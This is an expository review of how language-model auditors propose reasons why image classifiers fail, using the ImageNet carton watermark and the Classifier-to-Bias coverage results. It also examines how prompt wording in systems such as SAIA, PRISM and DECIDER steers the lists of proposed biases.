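# Bias toward familiar explanations when language models propose why another model fails

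## How language models are used to explain another model's failures

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It may do well on average and still fail systematically, for instance on pictures taken at night. People used to look for such patterns themselves, but researchers now use language models for part of this work. The language model, or a system built on one, acts as the auditor and suggests what might make another trained model, the target model, go wrong. Each suggestion is a failure hypothesis, a statement such as "it errs when the background is water", which someone can check against the target model's behaviour.

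Auditors may propose well-known causes (background, lighting, gender, skin tone) more readily than the facts about a target model warrant, and omit causes specific to one collection of images. Few experiments have measured this bias directly, but researchers have documented at least one such specific cause well.

### The watermark on the cartons

ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. One of the 1,000 classes in its standard version is "carton", meaning cardboard boxes. Many of the training photographs in that class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. They conjecture that pictures on the web already showed this pattern and that ImageNet inherited it.

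A watermark is a spurious feature of cartons, meaning that it appears with the correct label in the training data but does not make something a carton. Using the watermark makes a classifier more accurate during training and leads to errors only when the watermark is missing. None of the cartons in ImageNet's validation set, the pictures held back for measuring accuracy, has a watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets 48% of those cartons right, compared with 76% over all classes.

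Cartons without a watermark therefore look like an error slice, a describable group of inputs on which the target model does worse than on the rest. A single spurious feature can produce more than one error slice. Here, the second slice is other objects with a similar watermark, which the classifier may mistake for cartons. The 48% figure alone is not enough to identify the cause, because ResNet-50 might score badly on cartons simply because they resemble crates and packets. A further experiment is needed to tell these explanations apart.

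### Proposal and test

An automated audit has two steps. In the proposal step, the auditor lists hypotheses about why the target model fails. In the test step, the system checks each hypothesis, usually by finding or making images that differ in the proposed property and comparing the target model's answers.

Li and colleagues tested the carton watermark by laying a transparent line of Chinese text over the middle of every validation image and running a range of classifiers on the altered images. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. This drop is the most striking result but probably the weakest evidence, because text across the middle of an image can cause errors unrelated to cartons. The average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.56 percentage points, far less than the drop in accuracy.

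The result for the carton class itself is stronger evidence. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, even though covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise. The sample is small, with 50 validation pictures per class, so the rise amounts to 20 more correct answers. But accuracy on cartons rose for all 19 models in the main comparison, by between 8 and 52 points, and it is hard to see what else would raise it in every model.

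Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, identified the watermark from heatmaps rather than from a list of guesses. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, and the researchers sorted them into clusters so that an odd but recurrent pattern would stand out. They found that VGG16, another common classifier, used the central watermark to predict "carton". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes a second candidate, a domain name or timestamp that often appears in the bottom-right corner of the same pictures. This hypothesis needs a separate test. Li and colleagues put their text across the middle of the image, so their experiment does not show whether classifiers also use the mark in the corner.

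In an invented example, a language model told only that the target model sorts photographs and that one class is "carton" might reasonably suggest that the target model fails because of cluttered backgrounds, poor light, odd camera angles, partly hidden boxes, or flattened boxes. An engineer could test all five explanations on thousands of images, get a correct answer for each, and still miss the watermark, because none of the tests deliberately varies it. The experiment by Li and colleagues is easy to run, but someone must first propose the watermark as a possible cause.

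The limit is a matter of arithmetic. Call the share of the known causes that appear anywhere in the auditor's list its coverage, *c*, and let *t* be the share of those listed causes that the test step confirms. The audit then finds

share of known causes found = *c* × *t*,

which can never exceed *c*. Suppose a target model has ten known causes of failure, the auditor lists four of them, and the test confirms nine out of ten true causes that reach it. The audit finds 3.6 causes on average. A flawless test would raise that to 4, whereas one more true cause on the list, with the old imperfect test, would raise it to 4.5.

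A proposed explanation that is only roughly right may be enough to expose a failure. Li and colleagues found that classifiers responded to the watermark even when its wording differed from that in the training pictures, so a hypothesis as loose as "text laid over the image" could have exposed the problem. "Text in the image" might well have been too loose, because a system that searches for photographs matching those words would probably collect boxes with printed labels instead of images with text laid over them.

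Tools that involve no language model can have the same dependence on a name. *Counterfactual frequency tables* count how often changing one segment of an image, such as the sky or a saddle, changes the classifier's answer. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) looked for the effect of adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a horse-versus-zebra training set. To mark out the right segments, the researchers supplied the word "watermark" for every image. That is reasonable in a demonstration, where the experimenters know the answer, but a user who does not suspect watermarks would have no reason to supply the word.

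Human experts face this limit too. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) criticised the usual procedure at the time, in which experts guess at likely biases and then collect and label images to check the guesses. For a face classifier, people tend to think of age or gender but may overlook hair length or the presence of children in the picture, both of which can correlate with gender in a dataset. Li and Xu's program instead searches an image generator for a direction of change that strongly alters the classifier's output. A person then views the resulting series of pictures and names what is changing.

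### Proposing before and after seeing the errors

Language-model auditors use different information to propose reasons for another model's failures. Top-down proposals start from a description of the task, while bottom-up proposals start from the target model's actual mistakes. *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, by Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, presents a top-down system of the same name that needs no labelled images.

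Top-down proposal requires few resources, and it can also name conditions that are missing from the available pictures, such as night-time when every test photograph was taken around midday. However, it misses conditions that the task description does not suggest. For example, nothing in the phrase "classify photographs of cartons" suggests Chinese characters.

Bias-to-Text, which Guimard and colleagues used for comparison, works bottom-up. A captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong, and the system extracts recurring keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword by whether it fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. Other bottom-up tools look for patterns in the errors before describing them. Spotlight searches the target model's internal representation of the images for regions where the model performs badly, and Domino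 groups errors into coherent slices and describes them.

Bottom-up proposal looks at real failures, but it would very likely miss the carton watermark on the ordinary validation set. No validation carton has the watermark, so it is absent from both the cartons that ResNet-50 gets wrong and those it gets right. Comparing the two groups would not reveal it, and captions of the failures would describe plain boxes. This is an inference from the make-up of the validation set, not an experimental result. The evidence for the watermark is in the training images and the heatmaps. Bottom-up proposal can miss any cause that does not appear in the sampled errors or that the captions fail to mention.

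Guimard and colleagues compared both approaches on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes such as "young" and "blond hair". Bias-to-Text missed 92% of the biases identified from the labels, and Classifier-to-Bias missed about 81%. These figures probably overstate the failure, because a proposal counted as a match only if its wording was very close to the label's. They also don't separate the two steps of the audit, since a bias counts as missed whether the system never proposed it or proposed it and then measured too small an effect.

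### Stock categories and dataset-specific causes

A stock category is a type of cause that recurs in the literature whatever the dataset. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts published work by attribute, gives a rough idea of these categories. It includes gender, age, race, skin tone, illumination, background and texture, several of them under multiple tasks, but has no entry for watermarks. Some attributes receive far more attention than others. Among methods for learning general-purpose image features, the survey lists 28 works under gender, 11 under race, 9 under age and 2 under texture.

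The survey covers mostly attributes of people because it is about fairness, and a survey of robustness research would include more work on background and pose. More importantly, such counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often each attribute makes classifiers fail.

A dataset-specific cause arises from how one dataset was collected, and it is hard to guess without looking at that dataset. The carton watermark is a good example, although it is not confined to one dataset. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a much larger dataset whose images also come from the web, and classifiers trained on web images showed the same dependence on the watermark.

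A cause can also move from one of the two kinds to the other over time. Before anyone examined ImageNet's carton images, classifiers had been found to recognise horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark, by a watermark that appears on 15 to 20% of its horse pictures. A reader who knew about the horses could have guessed "watermark" for ImageNet, but probably not "Chinese characters on cartons". Anders and colleagues first posted their preprint in December 2019 and revised it a year later. By 2026, researchers were adding watermarks to images deliberately as a test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, adapts the watermarking procedure of Li and colleagues to ten ImageNet classes. It overlays words such as "church" on the images and keeps the pairs of class and word that reduce accuracy the most.

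A cause can remain unfamiliar to some researchers after it is published. Li and colleagues presented the carton watermark as their own discovery in 2023, more than two years after the revised preprint. But a language model trained on these papers may list watermarks for any image classifier, and for such an auditor the carton case is no longer a fair example of a cause that is hard to guess. Whether a cause counts as dataset-specific in the sense that matters here therefore depends partly on the auditor's training data.

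### Two claims that can come apart

The suspicion is that auditors propose stock categories too often and dataset-specific causes too rarely. People tend to treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other.

In a hypothetical set of ten target models, bad lighting causes failures in two, and each of the ten also has one cause specific to its own training data. Auditor A lists both lighting and the specific cause for all ten models, so it misses nothing but proposes lighting five times as often as it should. Auditor B lists only lighting, and only for the two models where it matters, so it does not overuse a stock category but misses all ten dataset-specific causes.

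With a reliable test step, A's eight needless hypotheses waste some images and computing time before they are rejected, but testing cannot recover the ten causes B omits. The two faults also need different remedies. An instruction to stop mentioning lighting would reduce A's waste, but it would make B lose the two true causes it had and gain nothing.

If an auditor may name only five causes, each stock category it lists leaves less room for causes specific to the dataset, so the claim that it overuses stock categories is partly tied to the claim that it misses dataset-specific causes. Even then, testing the first claim requires knowing how often the stock causes actually matter, which the lists don't show. An auditor that names lighting for nine out of ten target models names it too often if lighting matters in two of them, but is about right if it matters in nine.

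## What language models propose from a task description alone

An auditor's prior is what it would propose, and how readily, before it sees any evidence about the target model. Classifier-to-Bias, the top-down system that missed about 81% of the known biases on CelebA, shows such a prior fairly directly because its language model never receives an image, an error or an accuracy figure. Its proposals can come only from the task description, the instructions and what it learned in training. Guimard and colleagues also worked out how many of the misses occurred because the language model never proposed the right attribute.

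### From a description to a bias score

The user supplies a short description of the task and the class names. For each class, the system prompts Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from July 2024, to list attributes that might affect the target model's performance and the values each attribute can take. For the ImageNet class "birdhouse", Llama proposed shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical.

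The language model then writes a caption for every value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse", and the system collects 20 pictures per caption from Bing or from Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images. It searches Conceptual 12M with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Nobody labels the pictures, so the system treats every picture it retrieves for the birdhouse caption as a spherical birdhouse.

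Finally, the target model classifies the pictures, and the system compares its accuracy across the values of each attribute. Write *A*(*y*, *b*) for the accuracy on pictures of class *y* that have value *b*. If the attribute has *n* values, the bias score of *b* is

φ(*y*, *b*) = *A*(*y*, *b*) − (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*y*, *b′*),

where the sum runs over the other *n* − 1 values. To take invented figures, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 80% of cylindrical ones and 50% of spherical ones. The score for "rectangular" is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, and the score for "spherical" is 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35. In the actual experiment, one classifier did seem to do better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones, and ResNet-50 did better on minibuses by day than by night.

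Guimard and colleagues set the threshold for a bias at 0.05 in either direction. That threshold is low for 20 pictures per caption, because a single picture changes the accuracy by 0.05. Even if the target model's true accuracy is 80% for both values of a two-valued attribute, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Many weak scores will therefore be noise, even when every picture matches its caption.

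### Three lists for "smiling"

Before choosing Llama, Guimard and colleagues compared it with two other small models from 2024, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. They published what each model proposed for a classifier that decides whether a person in a CelebA portrait is smiling. The table groups the proposals by topic and shortens the values.

| Topic | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | bright, dim, shadowed | bright, dim, shaded | bright, dim, backlit, shadowed |
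| Expression | happy, sad, neutral, angry, surprised | smiling, neutral, frowning | smiling, neutral, frowning |
| Age | young, adult, elderly | young, old | young, middle-aged, older |
| Image quality | high or low resolution, blurry, distorted | high or low resolution | – |
| Pose or camera angle | front, profile, three-quarter | front, profile | – |
| Skin tone | – | fair, medium, dark | light, dark, tanned, pale |
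| Facial hair | – | present, absent | beard, moustache, clean-shaven, none |
| Glasses and headwear | – | glasses, hats (two separate attributes) | glasses, hats, masks, none |
| Cultural background | Western, Eastern, African, other | – | – |
| Background clutter | – | clean, cluttered | – |

Of the ten topics, lighting, expression and age appear in all three models' lists, five others appear in two, and cultural background and background clutter each appear in one. But expression restates what a smile classifier is supposed to detect, so "it does worse when the expression is frowning" isn't a failure hypothesis. Lighting and age are therefore the only usable hypotheses that all three models share.

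Almost everything in the table is a stock category or a close relative of one. The human experts whom Li and Xu criticised also tended to propose familiar explanations, such as "scene bias" for systems that recognise actions. The three models agree partly because the task description they received already mentioned age, expression, accessories, facial hair and skin tone. It also mentioned gender, which is in none of the lists. Llama did propose gender for "high cheekbones", so gender may be missing here only because of the particular class or run.

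Nothing in the lists concerns how CelebA was collected, as expected, because the description referred to human faces in general and did not name the dataset. A language model told that the pictures were of celebrities might have suggested stage make-up or the backdrops at film premieres. The lists therefore don't show whether the model lacks such ideas or just wasn't given the information that would prompt them.

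For objects, the proposed attributes are general, but their values are specific to the class. Llama's ten attributes for "minibus" were angle of view, background, colour, image quality, image resolution, lighting, object size, orientation, occlusion and reflection, nearly all of which apply equally well to other objects. For "birdhouse" it also named style and texture, with values such as rustic or wooden, and locations such as "on a tree".

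The results also include proposals that restate the target. Three of the ten strongest for FaceXFormer, the face classifier in the experiment, repeat the target, such as the value "young" for the class "young". Four of the ten strongest for ResNet-50 concern whether the object is in the picture, including "lighthouse absent" for the class "lighthouse". Such proposals push real candidates down a ranking by strength. Guimard and colleagues accept that these proposals are not biases and suggest a filter.

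### Where the annotated attributes dropped out

To measure coverage, Guimard and colleagues needed target models with known biases, which they identified using existing annotations. When one of CelebA's 40 attributes is the target, the other 39 are potential causes of failure. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's validation pictures with 16 factors, such as pose and background, that describe how a picture differs from a typical one of its class. For both datasets, they counted an attribute as a known bias for a class if the target model's accuracy on that class differed by more than five percentage points between pictures with and without the attribute.

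Each known bias then has one of four outcomes. The table gives the shares for the tests that used pictures from Bing.

| Outcome for a known bias | CelebA, FaceXFormer | ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | 70.89% | 66.88% |
| Proposed, but the test found no effect | 9.94% | 16.79% |
| Test found an effect in the wrong direction | 6.88% | 8.53% |
| Test found an effect in the right direction | 12.29% | 7.80% |
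| Total | 100% | 100% |

The share of biases never proposed was nearly the same for the three other ImageNet classifiers, between 66.67% and 67.07%. Coverage by this measure is about 29% on CelebA and 33% on ImageNet-X, so most known biases are left out before any testing.

Total losses exaggerate the proposal step's weakness relative to the test step, because the proposal step acts first and has more biases to lose. A fairer measure is the percentage of the biases reaching each step that are lost there. On CelebA, the proposal step loses 71% of the biases, and the test step loses 58% of what remains. On ImageNet-X with Bing pictures, the test step loses the larger share, 76% compared with 67% at the proposal step.

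The formula for the share of known causes found, *c* × *t*, gives the same result. On CelebA, coverage is 0.291 and the test confirms 0.422 of the biases that reach it, so 12.3% of biases are found. A flawless test would raise that to 29%, while a complete list would raise it to 42% if the current test worked equally well on the added causes. On ImageNet-X, a flawless test would find 33% and a complete list only 24%. Improving the list would therefore help more than improving the test for the face classifier, but not clearly for the object classifiers.

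When Guimard and colleagues searched for test pictures in CelebA itself instead of on the web, hits fell slightly, from 12.29% to 11.67%. Differences between web photographs and the original dataset are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss at the test step.

### How much of the loss is real

"Never proposed" really means that no proposal was close enough in wording to the annotation. The evaluation converts short captions such as "A photo of a young person" into vectors with SBERT, a model that places sentences of similar meaning near each other, and accepts a match if the similarity is at least 0.9. Guimard and colleagues printed some of the scores for the CelebA class "attractive", and they show how awkward any cut-off would be:

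- "Eyeglasses" and "glasses: present" score 0.93, so a threshold of 0.95 would reject a correct match.
- "Goatee" and "facial hair: present" score 0.83. At 0.9 the goatee counts as never proposed, although a test of facial hair might well have exposed the problem.
- "5 o'clock shadow" and "lighting: shaded" score 0.81, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept the pair.

The threshold changes the result considerably. On CelebA with Bing pictures, the two kinds of miss together make up 80.83% of known biases at the published threshold, 90.93% at 0.95 and 60.05% at 0.8. Biases never proposed are only one kind of miss, so coverage at 0.8 must be at least 40%. The same reasoning gives at least 57% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-X with pictures from Conceptual 12M. Some of the gain from loosening the threshold comes from false matches, like the one between stubble and shade.

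Reading the lists by eye also suggests that the published ImageNet-X figure is too low. Llama's minibus list includes background, colour, lighting, object size, occlusion and angle of view. A person would probably accept these as covering background, colour, darker, brighter, smaller, larger, pose, blocked by an object and blocked by a person. That is nine of the 16 factors, or 56%, well above the measured 33%. One class proves little, but it is hard to believe that a model that produces lists like this one misses two-thirds of such ordinary factors.

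The matching also seems to be one-to-one, because the program removes each matched pair before it looks for the next. CelebA has separate labels for goatee, moustache, sideburns, "no beard" and five o'clock shadow. An auditor that proposes "facial hair: present" could get credit for only one of them, no matter how loose the threshold is.

The annotations count a gap in accuracy as a bias, but a gap between pictures with and without lipstick doesn't make lipstick the cause. Heavy make-up, earrings and gender often go together in portraits, so one underlying cause can produce several "known biases", and an auditor that names the cause correctly will still miss most of its labels. The groups in ImageNet-X are also small. Each class has 50 validation pictures, so a factor might be present in only ten of them, and one extra mistake among those ten changes the accuracy by ten points. Some of the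 known biases are therefore probably chance differences that no auditor could have predicted, and coverage partly measures how much the auditor's vocabulary overlaps with the annotators'.

The directions of the effects support this suspicion. If the test step detected real biases on ImageNet-X, it should usually agree with the annotations about whether a factor helps or hurts. For ResNet-50, it got the direction right for 7.80% of known biases and wrong for 8.53%, no better than chance. This may be partly because of how the factors are defined. "Colour" in ImageNet-X means that the colour is unusual for the class, whereas a proposal such as "colour: green" specifies one colour, so there is no reason to expect their effects to agree in sign. On CelebA, where the labels are more concrete, the direction was right in 64% of detected cases.

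These problems mostly make coverage look worse than it is, but for the causes that matter most here, coverage could be worse than it looks. All 16 ImageNet-X factors would apply to almost any collection of photographs, and CelebA's labels describe faces, hair, clothing and blur. Neither set includes a dataset-specific cause like the watermark on the cartons, so the 67% and 71% can't support the claim that auditors miss such causes. Taken at face value, the ImageNet-X result would even count against the suspicion that auditors overuse stock categories, because the omitted factors were stock categories.

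### Detections outside the annotations

About 68% of the biases that Classifier-to-Bias detected on CelebA, and 82% on ImageNet-X, had no counterpart in the annotations. Guimard and colleagues present this as evidence that the system can discover biases no one had labelled. For example, FaceXFormer's accuracy on hats seemed to depend on whether the face was shown in three-quarter view, and ResNet-50's accuracy on hand planes, a woodworking tool, seemed to depend on whether the plane was green.

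However, the share does not measure discovery, because it includes restatements such as "lighthouse absent" and noise from comparisons between groups of 20 pictures. The pictures are also unreliable. Guimard and colleagues used a visual question-answering model, which answers written questions about images, to check whether each retrieved picture showed both the class and the proposed value. For Bing, only 46% of the face pictures and 43% of the object pictures passed. A score for "spherical birdhouses" may therefore be based largely on pictures of birdhouses with other shapes.

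They also used such a model to label the original validation pictures with the proposed values and then recalculated the biases. A detection scored 1 if the new result agreed, −1 if it showed the opposite effect and 0 otherwise. On average, Classifier-to-Bias scored 0.22 on CelebA and between 0.26 and 0.32 on ImageNet-X with Bing pictures. These averages are above 0, so the detections are not pure noise. But the check is weak for objects, because the question-answering model was correct only 39% of the time when Guimard and colleagues tested it on the ImageNet-X factors. The result about green hand planes still needs to be tested with properly controlled pictures.

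### How related systems compile their lists

Several earlier systems also start by asking a language model for attributes, but they look for skews in image collections or image generators' output rather than for a classifier's errors. Their proposal steps are useful for comparison because they differ in what they give the language model and which suggestions they discard.

*GELDA* (Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 a short phrase for a kind of image, such as "a photo of a bird". The model listed categories that distinguish such images, then examples within each category. For birds, the categories included habitat, plumage pattern and perching behaviour, which are much more specific to birds than image quality or lighting. For cars, one category was "features", and its examples covered object detection, apparently because the model confused features of cars with the technical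 term from computer vision.

Kabra and colleagues measured what share of the annotated attributes GPT-3.5 suggested for CelebA, a dataset of faces, and for datasets of clothing and birds. They varied both the number of categories and the number of examples per category from 3 to 20. Longer lists recovered more of the annotations. Beyond ten categories, further examples for faces and clothing mostly repeated earlier ones and added little, but recall for birds kept rising strongly. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the model can suggest most of the labelled attributes but still misses some.

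That result is hard to compare with the 29% coverage of Classifier-to-Bias on CelebA, although it looks far better. GELDA accepts a match at a similarity of 0.8, which Guimard and colleagues rejected as too loose for their own matching. GELDA also identifies which attributes images have, whereas Classifier-to-Bias scores only attributes that go with a drop or rise in accuracy.

*OpenBias* (2024), by D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, examines bias in text-to-image generators, meaning a skew in whatever the prompt leaves open. If the prompt is "A picture of a doctor" and the generator draws only men, the bias is in gender. A Llama model reads captions one at a time and proposes biases for each, so the final list depends heavily on the captions. With captions from COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, the list contains unusual entries such as kite colour, laptop brand and wave size.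 It also contains gender six times, for babies, children, persons, players, snowboarders and skateboarders. More varied descriptions evidently add less familiar attributes without displacing the familiar ones.

In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) likewise identify possible biases separately for each prompt instead of using a fixed set. They then compare the pictures for the original prompt with those for altered versions of it. Their released dataset covers 100 prompts with their associated biases. Proposing biases for each prompt has an advantage over working from one description of a whole task, because each prompt introduces a new situation. Image classifiers don't offer this advantage, because they come with class names but no such prompts.

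Two of these systems then discard rare suggestions. GELDA repeats each question and keeps the most frequent answers, and OpenBias keeps a bias only if at least 30 captions support it. Both rules remove errors and make the results more stable, but they also favour the language model's most common suggestions. Such a filter would probably delete an unusual cause that the language model suggested once in ten attempts, so the final list could be more conventional than the raw answers. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect.

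Two later comparisons also tested OpenBias. *MineTheGap* (2025) ran it on 200 prompts that its own method had selected because the resulting pictures showed strong biases. OpenBias had 19 distinct bias names at the end of its proposal step. For a prompt about a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it first suggested the type of animal and the basket's material, then dropped both because the prompt already specified them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias detected 31.1% of the biases in its benchmark, while its own method, which looks at the generated pictures, detected 91.6%. It adds that OpenBias was not designed for details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods, and both concern image generators, so they don't provide a second coverage figure for classifier failures.

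The coverage figures for Classifier-to-Bias come from one small model, Llama. Guimard and colleagues compared it with Gemma and Phi only by inspection and by number of proposals, which averaged 11 attributes per CelebA class for Llama, 7.6 for Gemma and 6.3 for Phi. A large model of 2026 would very likely produce longer and more varied lists if asked, but these annotations could not show whether the additions were causes peculiar to a dataset or simply more stock categories.

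## How the wording of the prompt steers the list

Some of a language model's apparent prior may come from the person who wrote the prompt. This is fairly easy to check for Classifier-to-Bias, because Guimard and colleagues published the instructions they gave Llama. Their description of the face task already included many of the attributes that Llama then proposed.

### Proposals that repeat the task description

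According to the description, face classifiers use images of human faces to identify attributes such as age, gender, expression, accessories (glasses and hats, for example), facial hair and skin tone. A classifier might have to recognise these attributes, but a language model looking for causes of failure can also use them as a ready-made list of possible causes.

For "smiling", six of Llama's ten proposals repeat something in the description: expression, glasses, headwear, facial hair, skin tone and age. Five of Phi's six proposals also do this, but only two of Gemma's six do. Guimard and colleagues also show ten attributes their system proposed for "brown hair". Six of them repeat the description, and this time they cover all six of its categories, including gender.

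Llama might have proposed age and skin tone without the hint, because both are prominent in fairness research. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how many of these proposals came from the description.

The other proposals are better evidence of a prior than skin tone or age, because simple repetition of the prompt can't explain them. For both "smiling" and "brown hair", Llama's remaining four attributes concern lighting, image quality, background clutter and the angle of the face or camera, although a smile and a hair colour have little in common. All four topics also appear in its list for "minibus", where the task description mentions only objects, scenes and concepts. Apart from the repeated items, lighting is the only topic that all three models' lists for "smiling" share.

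The description probably also raised Llama's coverage on CelebA, measured at 29%, because it named some of the answers in general terms. The answer key was the dataset's labels, which include "eyeglasses", "wearing hat", "goatee", "pale skin", "young" and "male".

The same words also appear in the final results. Of the ten strongest biases that the system detected in FaceXFormer, eight involve age, expression, skin tone or facial hair. But the target model's scores varied with the pictures retrieved for these attributes, so the prompt alone does not explain the results.

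### Instructions that favour ordinary causes

The general instructions for Classifier-to-Bias push more directly towards familiar causes by requiring biases that "should reflect common issues" arising from the training data or the model's architecture. Chinese characters on pictures of cartons are an uncommon issue, so an auditor could think of them and still reasonably leave them out to follow the instructions.

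The instructions also require every bias to be identifiable in images. That suits a test step that relies on finding pictures, but it conflicts with a use that Guimard and colleagues suggest for their system. They write that in medical imaging, the language model could propose the type of hospital or the imaging device as a cause. If the model followed the instructions literally, it would omit both unless they left a visible trace.

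The model must also list all the possible values of each attribute. This is easy for lighting, which can be bright or dim, and harder for something open-ended, such as an object that happens to appear in many of one class's training pictures. The format may therefore favour attributes with a few clear values, though it still allows unusual causes such as a watermark, which can be present or absent.

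One instruction works in the opposite direction by telling Llama to consider possible spurious correlations and types of failure. The combined effect of these instructions is unknown. Guimard and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals are sensitive to prompting and that other strategies might improve them. Their supplementary material compares language models, thresholds and sources of pictures, but not prompt wordings.

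*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives another example of how framing might matter, although its target models are language models. The system looks for concepts that influence a target model's answers without the model mentioning them. Its auditor reads sample inputs and must identify high-level concepts that could affect how a "malicious or biased human" would respond. This wording probably draws attention to social prejudice, since few people would expect something like a document's formatting to sway a malicious human.

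The auditor must also look for generalisable patterns, which is sensible because nobody can test a pattern that occurs only once. In principle, this allows dataset-specific causes such as the carton watermark, which recurs across many pictures. But an auditor might still take "high-level" and "generalisable" to mean categories that apply to any dataset.

### How three other systems ask

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) present SAIA, an agent that proposes and tests explanations for an image classifier's behaviour over several rounds. Its prompt lists four categories of bias:

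- contextual biases, which concern settings and environments
- demographic biases, such as differences across race, gender and age
- technical biases, which cover lighting, angle, scale and image quality
- spurious biases, which the prompt describes only as correlations between classes and spurious features.

The prompt then gives two examples, a dog classifier biased toward white dogs and a surfboard classifier biased toward surfboards on a beach. The four categories appear again in the prompt that SAIA receives when it reconsiders a conclusion.

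This list is part of SAIA. The closest competitor in the experiments is an agent modelled on an earlier system, MAIA, which tests hypotheses but does not reconsider its conclusion. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues gave both agents the same tools and the same underlying language model. They don't specify whether the MAIA-style agent also received the list, and they report no experiment that removes it from SAIA, so their results can't show whether the list helped or hurt.

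The question matters because the prompt covers most of the right answers. The researchers tested SAIA on target models with a planted cause, a dependence they built in so that the right answer is known. By a count of the published list of target models, about 70% of the planted causes are settings, ages or genders, which all fall under categories in the prompt. Another fifth are colours, which the white-dog example illustrates. SAIA still had to discover which setting or colour mattered, but its success on these models is weak evidence that it would find a kind of cause that its prompt doesn't suggest.

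*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name spurious features in order to reduce CLIP's dependence on them. Its first prompt is much more open than SAIA's. It gives the class names and requests a list of potential bias attributes, with no categories or examples.

A later prompt turns those attributes into descriptions of scenes, and this one does contain an example, which pairs pandas with bamboo and camels with desert. The example comes too late to affect the original list. However, the later prompt also requires the language model to list attributes alongside the scenes, and the example could steer that list towards habitats.

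Habitat is the right answer for Waterbirds, one of the two datasets in the experiments, because most of its water birds appear against water and most of its land birds against land. The example doesn't help with CelebA, where the usual test concerns hair colour and gender. PRISM still raised accuracy on CelebA's worst-performing group from 72.8% to 84.0%, so its success doesn't depend entirely on the example.

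Even in an open request, the class name is a cue. Molahasani and colleagues explain that a language model learns which words occur together, so "camel" readily leads to "desert" whether or not the two are causally connected. "Carton" might similarly lead to warehouses or milk, but it is unlikely to lead to a supplier's watermark.

They also checked whether associations in text resemble CLIP's errors on pictures, by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. CLIP did worst on different groups in the two tests, although its lowest accuracy was similar (33.1% for text and 38.3% for pictures). The group that scored 33.1% in text scored 87.6% in pictures. An association can therefore be strong in text but matter much less in pictures.

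In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues prompt GPT-3 to "List visually descriptive attributes of" each class, without mentioning bias or failure. Their example for cats lists whiskers, pointy ears, paws and slitted eyes. The system then trains a second classifier that relies on such attributes, and it predicts that the original classifier has failed when the two disagree. To explain the failure, it finds which attributes it must weaken in the second classifier to reproduce the original's answer. When the original misclassified a cat as a dog, the explanation was that it had relied too little on features such as thin whiskers.

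This wording should exclude lighting and image quality, because neither describes a cat, but it also excludes everything else outside the object. If a classifier gets a water bird wrong because the background is land, DECIDER can report that the classifier neglected the bird's bill or feet, but not that it relied on the background.

| Prompt | What the language model must list | Categories named | Examples given |
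|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-to-Bias, faces | Visual biases that reflect common issues | Age, gender, expression, accessories, facial hair, skin tone | Glasses, hats |
| Classifier-to-Bias, objects | The same | None | None |
| SAIA | Hypotheses about what changes the classifier's confidence | Contextual, demographic, technical, spurious | White dogs, surfboards on a beach |
| PRISM, opening prompt | Potential bias attributes for the classes | None | None |
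| PRISM, later prompt | Scenes that combine classes and attributes | None | Pandas with bamboo, camels with desert |
| DECIDER | Attributes that describe the class | None | None |

None of the published prompts specifies how many causes or attributes the language model should name. PRISM's later prompt sets a number, but only for the scene descriptions.

### Which effects have direct evidence

The list could depend on the categories the prompt names, the examples it gives, whether it asks for common or surprising causes, and how many answers it requests. To measure the effect of one of these features, an experimenter would have to vary only that feature and keep the task and the language model the same.

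No such comparison seems to exist for named categories in prompts about the failures of image classifiers. The two descriptions in Classifier-to-Bias happen to come close, since one names categories and the other doesn't, but their classes and target models also differ. A proper comparison would take little work, since it would only require running the system several times with the sentence that lists facial attributes and several times without it.

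The effect of examples is equally uncertain. Neither the SAIA paper nor *PRISM* reports a version with the example removed or replaced. Replacing the example with one from outside the usual categories, such as a watermark, could show whether the auditor generalises to other unusual explanations or just starts proposing watermarks.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested how a worse list affects the system's failure predictions. On Waterbirds, they added five attributes from the wrong class to each list, and in a separate test they removed five correct ones. They scored the predictions with a correlation coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.34 with the wrong attributes added and to 0.33 with the correct ones removed. The best competing method scored 0.28. The content of the list clearly matters, but the researchers edited the lists directly,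 so the experiment doesn't show how much rewording the prompt would have changed them.

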